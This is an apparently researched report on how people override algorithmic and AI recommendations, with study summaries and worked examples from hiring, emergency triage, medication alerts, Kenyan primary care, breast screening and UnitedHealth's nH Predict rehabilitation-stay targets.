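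Participants first chose without AI, then did three more rounds with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Moderately biased advice copied or reversed the preferences of three real language models. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often participants favoured white candidates for the eight high-paid jobs.

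| AI advice | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Evenly split | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, participants treated the groups about equally. When the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still mostly followed it. Even participants who called the advice poor were about 45 percent less likely to favour white candidates for the high-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

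Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. This made them about 13 percent more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment may exaggerate how much recruiters would defer to a tool. The participants were members of the public filling imaginary jobs, and because the candidates were equally qualified, participants had no strong reason to reject any single recommendation. The equal qualifications also made the bias hard to catch, because each recommendation was reasonable by itself and the discrimination showed up only as a pattern across many choices. A reviewer who sees one vacancy at a time could miss it even after checking every file carefully.

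### Recruiters who kept the final decision

In some field trials, recruiters have been too reluctant to take advice. *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2024) describes a registered trial that used applications for teaching jobs. It compared people screening alone, people who could see a score from GPT-4 (some with its reasons as well) and GPT-4 alone. That model is now long outdated. Letting the AI screen alone raised success later in the hiring process by 11 percentage points, a 73 percent improvement on people alone, which implies a rise from about 15 to 26 percent. People who could see the AI's advice did no better than those who couldn't, because they systematically disregarded it. They thought the AI couldn't tell which signs of teaching quality mattered.

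Recruiters depart from a score more successfully when they have new evidence. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), an AI interviewed 1,108 applicants for technical jobs at a recruitment company, micro1, where two of the researchers work. All the recruiters saw each applicant's CV and a score for how well it matched the job. Some also saw a report on the skills the applicant showed in the AI interview. The recruiters with the report chose people whose CV scores were almost 6 points lower, but 46 percent of their finalists passed a final interview, compared with 29 percent of the other recruiters' finalists. The hiring managers who held the final interviews didn't know which recruiters had seen the report.

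There were only 140 finalists, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. A second experiment found a similar gap, but chance could explain it. The researchers also couldn't see how well people did once hired. One possible reason these recruiters' departures from a score worked out better than the managers' in the job-test study is that CVs often overstate skills. In the second experiment, about 21 percent of people who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill that they couldn't demonstrate at all.

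An AI can also gather information without recommending anything. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a trial with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Either a recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each applicant, and a recruiter always made the hiring decision. The trial has no override rate because the AI made no recommendations. Recruiters offered jobs to 9.7 percent of applicants in the AI group and 8.7 percent in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 percent more likely to get a job and stay at least a month.

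The higher number of offers doesn't seem to have lowered standards. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6 percent more likely to still be employed after a month. In a September revision of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the trial.

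The largest count of ignored recommendations comes from Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies for which an AI suggested 100 candidates to a recruiter there. Recruiters skipped the list for 37 percent of vacancies and searched the CV database themselves. Skipping the list isn't quite the same as overriding it, since a recruiter searching alone may contact some of the people on it. The table shows how likely women in the database were to be chosen at each stage, relative to men.

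| Candidates | Women's chance as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions | 70% |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 81% |
| Contacted from the list | 79% |
| Found by recruiters' own searches after checking the list | 88% |

The Jobindex recruiters reduced the AI's bias, whereas the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment passed it on. One difference is that Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and sex from recruiters. The recruiters were also professionals who typically looked at dozens of CVs per vacancy and could search beyond the AI's list. But they chose when to skip the list, so the vacancies where they skipped it may have differed from the others. The percentages also compare women with men across the whole database, so part of the gap could come from which jobs were on offer. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired.

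In other cases, human judgement would have made hiring less equal. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI scored the same recorded interviews for American technology jobs. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were at least twice as good at predicting applicants' careers a year later. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected how they judged the rest.

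The AI's advantage at predicting who gets hired elsewhere may be partly circular, because most of America's 100 largest companies use the same tool and its scores could help determine whom they hire. But this wouldn't explain why recruiters' judgements changed during the day.

### Limits when an override can discriminate

An employer therefore can't assume that overrides make hiring fairer, or that they make it less fair. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women with equal qualifications apply for a job, and a tool recommends interviewing 130 of the men and 70 of the women. Two teams of recruiters each make 60 overrides, dropping 30 of the recommended applicants and adding 30 others:

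| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Women's chance as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 130 | 70 | 54% |
| Team A | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Team B | 160 | 40 | 25% |

Both teams have an override rate of 6 percent, which is inside the prison band, but one removed the tool's bias and the other made it much worse. A rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign, which would flag Team B and the tool. As in fair lending, an employer has to compare outcomes by group to see this difference. The employer should start with the tool's recommendations, because recruiters who follow a biased tool will leave very few overrides to examine.

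The job-test study supports an upper limit on overrides in jobs like the ones it covered. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel showing that a cap on exceptions is sometimes the best policy, but the study doesn't establish where to set the cap. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion mainly for managers who make many exceptions, and warn that limits could demoralise managers. Firms could also give managers more feedback on how their hires turn out, or tie managers' pay more closely to those results.

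The case for a lower limit is weaker. In the job-test study, a minimum would have required the managers whose hires stayed longest to make more exceptions. A 5 percent minimum also wouldn't have flagged the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. When the advice was severely biased, they went against it 9 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the job and the direction of the bias, but their shortlists were still heavily skewed.

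Recruiters who stop paying attention are still a concern. In Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. A very good tool may leave recruiters less practised at noticing its occasional mistakes, but a low override rate alone wouldn't show whether this had happened.

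*Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study, found that AI shaped recruiters' choices at earlier stages while they believed they were still in charge. An override rate can be misleading because it misses this earlier influence. If a tool hides 700 of 1,000 applicants and recruiters change 30 of the 300 recommendations they see, their override rate of 10 percent looks healthy, but nobody has checked the tool's 700 rejections.

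## Medical triage and clinical alerts: high and low override rates can both be right

Nurses may be right to override one program in fewer than one case in ten while doctors in the same hospital are right to override another in more than nine in ten, mainly because the programs differ in how often they are wrong. Hospitals can judge overrides more easily than banks or courts can, because staff usually see what happens to a patient whichever decision they make. But the decision affects the patient's care, so it can change the outcome that researchers use to judge it.

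### Sorting patients in the emergency department

A triage nurse decides how urgently each patient arriving at an emergency department needs care. Many departments use five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. A program called TriageGO proposes a level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked in three emergency departments of one American health system, which introduced it between 2021 and 2023.

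The program uses facts that nurses already collect, including age, vital signs, the main complaint and existing medical problems. It uses these to estimate the patient's chances of critical care or death in hospital, of emergency surgery, and of any hospital admission. If either of the first two chances passes a set threshold, the program recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short plain-language explanation within seconds, and can choose another level.

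After the departments adopted TriageGO, nurses moved many patients out of the middle level:

| Level the nurse assigned | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Level 3 patients typically have long waits because staff see the most urgent patients immediately and often send the least urgent to a fast track for quick treatment. The median visit fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other changes, Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the program. Some of the researchers work for Danaher, the vendor's parent group.

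*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the original study by Taylor and colleagues, reports that visits did not get shorter at the expense of serious cases. Nurses with the program were better at recognising patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, and high-urgency patients' wait for critical care fell by more than two hours. But the study compared each department with its own earlier results, so other changes may have contributed, and it didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department.

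Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who often agreed with the program and nurses who often didn't. The first group generally did better than the program alone, and the second always did worse. A nurse can agree most of the time and still improve on a program by choosing the exceptions well. Suppose that it gives 100 of 1,000 patients the wrong level:

| | Nurse who changes 50 levels | Nurse who changes 250 levels |
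|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong overrides | 10 | 190 |
| Patients left at the wrong level | 70 | 230 |

The nurse who changes 250 levels catches more of the program's mistakes but leaves over three times as many patients at the wrong level. Unlike in the mid-Atlantic bail study, an upper limit here would have flagged the less accurate nurses. But it might not have improved their decisions. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses who agreed with the program more often may have been better clinicians, who could tell when it was right.

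A larger study of overrides, summarised in Physician's Weekly, covered 229,744 adults at an emergency department that used a computerised version of Canada's triage scale. Nurses changed the computer's level for 19,566 of them (8.5 percent), usually upwards.

These overrides seem to have been right on average. Among patients whose level the nurses changed, those the nurses put at level 4 or 5 were less likely to die, be admitted to hospital or need an intensive care consultation than those the computer had put there. Those the nurses put at level 1 or 2 had these outcomes at least as often as those the computer had put there. A more urgent level could itself lead to more consultations and admissions, which would make the nurses' decisions look better than they were. This is less likely to explain the pattern in deaths, because faster care should prevent some of them.

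Nurses did less well when they had to make a prediction about every patient. Epocrates reports that Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and a machine learning model 85.4 percent, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't improve on the model alone. By contrast, the nurses in the Canadian-scale study intervened for only about one patient in twelve, presumably when something worried them. Predicting admission also differs from judging urgency, since a patient can need a hospital bed without being in immediate danger.

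The usual direction of overrides also depends on the recommender. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that generative AI tends to rate patients as too urgent. Good nurses using such a tool would mostly lower its urgency ratings. A hospital that expected mostly upward overrides, as in the Canadian-scale study, might wrongly conclude that these nurses were careless.

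McLeod, in *Influence of electronic triage decision-support on hospital admission*, reports that a triage tool in Ontario seemed to shift patients in the other direction, to less urgent levels. It had little effect on how soon patients saw a doctor or how many were admitted to hospital. Admission rates rose among patients at levels 3 and 4, as they would if those levels now included somewhat sicker patients. McLeod concludes that it is unknown whether nurses had been rating these patients as too urgent before or the tool was now rating them as not urgent enough.

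### Medication alerts that doctors mostly dismiss

Many hospitals use programs that alert doctors when they order a drug that might harm the patient, perhaps because of an allergy or another medicine. The alert is a recommendation to reconsider the order, and the doctor overrides it by going ahead. Bell, Garfield and colleagues observed staff on three heart wards at an English hospital override 69 percent of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, 2018). Poly, Islam and colleagues note that many studies have found frequent overrides, which has raised questions about patient safety and the alerts themselves (*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2020).

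Someone has to read the patients' records to decide whether the alerts or the doctors are at fault. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes such a review of emergency patients. The hospital's program had produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 drug orders in less than a year. The reviewers chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode and examined 382 cases, including 200 overrides. Only 28 of the 382, or 7.3 percent, were clinically relevant.

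This implies that most of the overrides were reasonable. Even if the 200 alerts that doctors overrode included all 28 relevant ones, the other 172 were irrelevant, so at least 86 percent of the overrides did no harm. Likewise, at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors didn't override were irrelevant. Those alerts could have done harm if they led a doctor to withhold a useful drug.

A doctor with perfect judgement would override nearly 93 percent of alerts like these. If the hospital imposed the 15 percent upper limit from prisons, doctors would have to follow at least 850 of every 1,000 alerts, although only about 73 would be relevant. At least 777 patients would have their prescriptions changed for no good reason. However, the reviewers chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so the 7.3 percent doesn't apply to all of the hospital's alerts.

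Doctors can override alerts just as often when the alerts deserve attention. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Over three years, prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts, or 78.2 percent. Reviewers checked 289 of these overrides and judged 29.4 percent appropriate. If that sample was typical, prescribers inappropriately overrode about 55 percent of all the alerts.

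The emergency department should remove or improve many of its alerts, while the outpatient service has good reason to reduce overrides. The outpatient alerts could be improved too. Most of the appropriate overrides there involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in kidney function, so a program that looked at several test results might avoid some needless warnings.

Alert fatigue may explain part of the problem. People who see too many unhelpful warnings can stop reading even the important ones. Kidney alerts made up about 2 percent of the 197,288 alerts from the outpatient program, so prescribers saw most of them among other warnings. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer kidney alerts overrode 70 percent on average, while the 40 who received more overrode 90.5 percent.

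The prescribers with the most overrides made slightly less appropriate overrides than other prescribers. This counts against the alternative explanation that prescribers who see many kidney alerts override more because they know these patients and drugs well.

Reviewers who call an override appropriate only when the alert was inaccurate will count some good decisions as mistakes. A doctor may rightly override an accurate drug-interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs for years and has regular blood tests. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, therefore assessed separately whether a Saudi hospital's alerts should have appeared and whether doctors were right to override them.

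### Red warnings at clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, had similar trouble getting staff to act on warnings. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older language model, which checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment for problems.

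The officer sees a green tick if the model finds nothing wrong. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red warning opens a window that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer can then keep the original decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the model still checked the notes but didn't show its warnings. The researchers could therefore see how often notes improved without a warning, which an ordinary override rate doesn't measure.

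Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last check on at least one part of the visit was still red.

| | Warnings shown | Warnings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that started red, at the beginning | 45% | 45–50% |
| Visits that started red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |
| Visits left in red, at the beginning | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Visits left in red, at the end | 20% | 40% |

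At first, clinicians who saw the warnings left about as many visits in red as those who didn't. By the end they left half as many, and fewer of their visits started red, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes without a warning.

The final 20 percent is a share of all visits, including those with no red warning. At least 35 percent of visits had a red warning, so clinicians left up to 57 percent of those visits in red. Most people would probably expect an override rate to measure something close to this second figure, which makes the problem look much larger than 20 percent does.

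Clinicians ignored many warnings for reasons that had little to do with disagreement. The model was often slow to respond. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, and others had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it. In early tests, the model gave too many red warnings about missing medical history, so Penda raised the threshold to prevent alert fatigue.

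Penda made the tool faster and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. It also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. These changes coincided with better care, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing who had the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, though that difference could be due to chance. In the main period that followed, they made 12.7 percent fewer. For diagnostic errors, the reduction grew from 6.4 to 16 percent.

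This is evidence that too many overrides can waste good advice, although Penda was improving the tool while it pressed clinicians to use it. The benefit was also larger in visits where the model gave a red warning. When that warning was about the diagnosis, clinicians who could see it made 31.5 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those who couldn't.

But not every red warning deserved the same attention. The table shows how often the reviewing doctors found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last colour the model gave each part of the visit.

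| Part of the visit | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

These figures include visits where the warnings were hidden, so they measure the model's accuracy more than the clinicians' judgement. A red warning was a useful sign of errors in treatment and diagnosis but not in tests, where the error rate was about the same for every colour. So Penda had good reason to make clinicians follow red warnings about treatment, but much less reason to do so for tests.

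Even for diagnosis, the doctors found no meaningful error in more than half of the visits left in red. They also often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on diagnosis was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

So a left-in-red rate of zero may not be the best target. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates went from leaving up to 20 percent of visits in red to leaving none. They may have dealt with every real problem, or started doing whatever cleared the warning. A clinician can clear some warnings by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care. The reviewing doctors also worked from the notes, so part of the measured improvement may have been better record-keeping. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest.

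The effect on patients is still uncertain. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with warnings said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Two patients died during the study, and iAfrica reports that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. About half of the clinicians couldn't see any alerts, so that finding alone doesn't show that anyone ignored one. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff worked on it.

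A later randomised trial at Penda covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that a panel of Kenyan family doctors again found better diagnoses and treatment plans among clinicians with the tool. Treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that didn't go away, were 23 percent less common, but too few occurred for the difference to be statistically significant. One researcher estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

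Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer there, told the reporter that the advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but a yellow alert advised checking his heart because it was beating fast. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had ignored the alert, Penda would not have caught the mistake by counting only unresolved red warnings.

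### A safety net in breast screening

Very few women in Germany's breast screening programme have breast cancer. *Nationwide real world implementation of AI* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, in which 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI. Among the 260,739 women they used it for, they found cancer in 6.7 of every 1,000.

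Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI* describes one of the AI's functions as a safety net. If a radiologist has judged a scan normal but the AI classifies it as suspicious, the AI highlights the suspicious area so that the radiologist can look again. The radiologist can then change the original judgement or keep it, and keeping it counts as an override.

Because the radiologist decides first, each of these warnings involves a real disagreement. Radiologists can't just agree with the AI without having looked for themselves, at least if they don't rely on the safety net to catch what they miss. But the safety net can only prompt a radiologist to call back a woman they had judged healthy, not to reconsider calling back a woman whose scan the AI considers normal.

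An excellent radiologist could have an extremely high override rate here. Suppose, for illustration, that radiologists judge 10,000 scans normal and miss cancer in eight of them. The AI flags seven of those eight, along with 150 healthy women:

| | Ideal radiologist | Radiologist who dismisses every warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 157 | 157 |
| Overrides | 150 | 157 |
| Override rate | 95.5% | 100% |
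| Cancers found because of the warnings | 7 | 0 |

A radiologist who acts on every warning that is really cancer and one who dismisses them all would have override rates less than five percentage points apart. An upper limit of 97 percent would separate the two over many thousands of scans, but a radiologist might see only a handful of warnings in a month and rightly dismiss them all. The screening programme would learn more by checking which dismissed warnings turned out to be cancer.

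The safety net could also be worthwhile even if 95 percent of its warnings are false, because a second look takes little time and the radiologist doesn't have to call the woman back. If the radiologist had to call back everyone the AI flagged, the programme would have to weigh the seven cancers against putting 150 healthy women through more tests and a good deal of worry.

### When researchers made the advice wrong

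High override rates can be right when most warnings are false, but doctors also accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that measured this in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

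One group of doctors received AI suggestions that were free of errors. The researchers had put serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions, in three of the six cases according to Patel. The doctors could accept, change or reject any suggestion. Those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the other group, and were 18.3 percentage points less likely to put the correct diagnosis first.

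The overall difference of 11.6 points may understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, since three of the flawed group's six cases contained no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the difference in the other three was about 23 points. About 30 percent of participants didn't consult the AI at all, so the loss was probably larger for those who did.

The trial shows that training and the freedom to refuse didn't prevent doctors from following bad advice. It doesn't show that doctors would have done better without AI advice, because both groups had it. The doctors were also diagnosing fictional patients from written descriptions, so they couldn't examine anyone or ask another question, two of the main ways a doctor might discover a mistake. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial that tested whether a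 nudge would make doctors more careful. It involved 72 doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1.

The results support some kind of lower limit on overrides, but an ordinary minimum override rate would be a poor one. When half the suggestions are wrong, a doctor should override about half. But if a hospital's AI were wrong in 2 percent of cases, a 5 percent minimum would force even a perfect doctor to reject some correct advice. A doctor could also meet the minimum by changing minor details and still accept every dangerous error.

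A hospital could instead set a minimum for how many serious errors doctors catch in a test. It could give them simulated cases, some with good advice and some with bad, and count both the errors they catch and the good suggestions they reject. If a doctor caught only two of ten planted errors, the hospital would have a reason to investigate that the doctor's everyday override rate could not provide.

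### Limits that depend on severity and direction

The break-even calculation from lending also applies to warnings. If M is the harm from ignoring a correct warning and C the harm from acting on a false one, following a warning is better on average when its chance of being right exceeds C / (M + C). The required chance falls quickly as the danger grows:

| Ignoring a correct warning does | Follow the warning if its chance of being right exceeds |
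|---|---|
| As much harm as acting on a false one | 50% |
| 5 times as much harm | 16.7% |
| 20 times as much harm | 4.8% |
| 100 times as much harm | 1.0% |

This calculation changes how we should read the emergency medication alerts, of which only 7.3 percent were relevant. If the doctor had no further information, overriding all of them would be better than following all of them unless ignoring a relevant alert did nearly 13 times as much harm as following an irrelevant one. A warning about a fatal allergy could easily meet that standard, particularly if another drug would work just as well, but a warning about a mild stomach upset wouldn't. Doctors can do better than either policy by checking the patient's record, but they will only do that if the hospital hasn't buried the serious alerts among trivial ones.

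A hospital should therefore calculate separate override rates for serious and minor alerts. If doctors override 95 percent of minor alerts, the hospital should probably remove most of them. If they override 95 percent of warnings about fatal reactions, someone should read the records immediately. In a combined count of 900 minor alerts and 100 serious ones, doctors could override every serious alert and the overall rate could still be lower than many hospitals' rate for minor alerts alone.

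For example, doctors who override 720 of the minor alerts and all 100 serious ones have an overall override rate of 82 percent, the same as doctors who override 800 of the minor alerts and only 20 of the serious ones.

Direction matters in the same way for triage. A nurse who wrongly raises a patient's level makes other people wait longer, while a nurse who wrongly lowers it may leave a very sick person in the waiting room. Suppose that two departments each see 1,000 patients and override 80 levels, and that a quarter of the overrides in each direction are wrong. If a wrong downward override does ten times as much harm as a wrong upward one, the results are very different:

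| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Upward overrides | 60 | 20 |
| Downward overrides | 20 | 60 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong upward overrides | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong downward overrides | 5 | 15 |
| Total harm (one wrong upward override = 1) | 65 | 155 |

The even split that the prison guide recommends would make little sense here. A department could accept a fairly high rate of upward overrides but have a senior nurse review every case in which a nurse moved a patient down from the computer's level 1 or 2. Insurers that predict how long patients need care face a similar imbalance, since ending care too early has very different consequences from paying for extra days.

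Upward overrides still need a limit, because a department that treats nearly everyone as urgent can't give priority to those who are. They can also harm the patient they are meant to protect. In departments with a fast track, someone at level 4 may see a clinician sooner than someone at level 3, so a cautious nurse who moves a patient up from 4 to 3 could make that patient wait longer. A department should check how each level affects waiting times before it treats upward overrides as the safe choice.

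## UnitedHealth: staff told to stay within 1 percent of a prediction

UnitedHealth is the largest health insurer in the United States. According to internal documents, its subsidiary naviHealth expected staff in 2023 to keep patients' time in rehabilitation within 1 percent of what a model predicted. This limited how far staff could depart from a recommendation, whereas most of the limits described so far restrict how often they may do so.

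The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the government insurance for older and some disabled Americans. After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may move from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that offers daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there. For decades, some nursing homes made money by keeping patients longer than necessary. A Medicare Advantage insurer has the opposite incentive, because it saves money when patients leave sooner.

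Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the health news site STAT, describe how the model, nH Predict, works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The model finds similar people in a database of 6 million patients, estimates how long this patient will stay, and proposes a discharge date.

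According to former employees, the length-of-stay estimates became recommendations after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020, because managers then expected staff to act on them. The documents show a target of keeping the gap between actual and estimated stays to 3 percent for 2022 and less than 1 percent for 2023. Former case managers said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

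### Four hours for one patient, or an average for many

In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day although she couldn't dress herself. A federal judge later called that decision "at best, speculative". The 1 percent target, which came after Walter's case, would allow a deviation of about four hours from a 16.6-day prediction, so a single extra day would be six times the limit.

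However, the documents describe the target as an average. If the model predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total at most 101 days. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target used company-wide data, didn't apply to any individual patient's care and was one of several performance measures. But one document lists it among a case manager's own goals, and former case managers said supervisors held them to it personally.

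An average of this kind limits the total size of the deviations, not their number. One case manager in the STAT articles had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. Suppose that the model predicts 17 days for all 27, or 459 days in total. The 1 percent target then allows 4.6 extra days. Here is how two case managers might do:

| | Case manager A | Case manager B |
|---|---|---|
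| Changes | One patient stays 10 days longer | 13 patients stay 5 days longer and 13 leave 5 days earlier |
| Stays that differ from the prediction | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| Total days | 469 | 459 |
| Deviation from the predicted total | +2.2% | 0% |
| Meets the 3 percent target | Yes | Yes |
| Meets the 1 percent target | No | Yes |

A departs from the model so rarely that it would be a sign of possible rubber-stamping under the prison guide. Yet A misses the 1 percent target, while B meets it despite departing from nearly every prediction. To give one patient ten more days and still meet the target, A would have to discharge other patients early, whether or not they were ready.

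The target also had no lower limit, so a group that stayed fewer than 100 days would meet it too. The 2023 version counted "short stays", which include patients who soon went back to hospital. If someone with a predicted stay of 17 days returned to hospital on day 5, the case manager could use the remaining 12 days for other patients. The 2022 document didn't mention short stays, so the change from 3 to 1 percent may have tightened the target less than it seems.

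### How accurate the model would have to be

A sensible tolerance depends on how far the predictions usually are from what patients need. naviHealth had published no study of this by 2023 and couldn't point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed one. There are good reasons to expect large errors, because patients can get worse after the prediction, and the length of past stays depended partly on whether people had family to help them or could afford to pay. The model allotted 20 days to one woman whose right side was paralysed after a stroke, when the average for severely impaired stroke patients is almost double that.

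A 1 percent target would be hard to meet for small groups even if the model were right on average. Suppose patients need 17 days on average, as predicted, with a standard deviation of five days. The table shows how often a group would exceed the target if every patient stayed exactly as long as they needed.

| Group | 1 percent of predicted days | Chance of exceeding the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient | 4 hours | 49% |
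| 27 patients | 4.6 days | 43% |
| 10,000 patients | 1,700 days | Under 0.1% |

A case manager with 27 patients would therefore miss the target more than four times in ten through bad luck alone. Across the whole company, random errors would nearly cancel out, so the spokesperson's version of the target is much more reasonable.

But averaging doesn't remove a systematic error. If patients needed 5 percent longer than the model predicted, 10,000 of them would need 8,500 extra days in total, five times the 1 percent margin. Staff could then meet the target only by ending care too soon. Before setting a company-wide target, the insurer would have to check that the predictions weren't too short.

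UnitedHealth couldn't check the predictions' accuracy using stays recorded while the target was in force, because staff were trying to make those stays match the predictions. One presentation showed case managers meeting the target early in 2023 and slightly exceeding it by the summer. Either accurate predictions or case managers ending care on the predicted date could have produced this result. A fairer test would use patients whose case managers had no target and follow them after they went home.

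### A guide, according to UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the model to deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nH Predict helps staff plan for discharge, for example by arranging care at home, and schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies. According to the company, its case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, can approve more care but can't deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to a doctor, and only doctors issue denials, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on the model.

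The target could still increase denials under this arrangement. Suppose coordinators consider 100 requests for more time, approve 80 and refer 20 to doctors, who deny half. Ten patients lose their cover. If coordinators worried about the target refer 50 instead, and doctors still deny half, 25 patients lose it. The increase would be smaller if doctors read the files carefully enough to recognise that the additional cases were stronger.

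In 2021, coordinators complained that doctors had gone against their recommendations and cut off payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its doctors to read every document in a case. The articles rely on internal documents and a few current and former employees, so they don't show how common the problem was.

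naviHealth's training material also told case managers how to respond if a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave. They were to explain that the prediction already allowed for how ill the patient was, and ask "Why would this patient be any different?" This is a good question if the case manager wants to know, since it invites the nurse to supply facts that the model lacks. The company said that the material was meant to draw out such evidence. But a case manager who was close to the limit had a reason to reject even a good answer.

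### The claim of a 90 percent error rate

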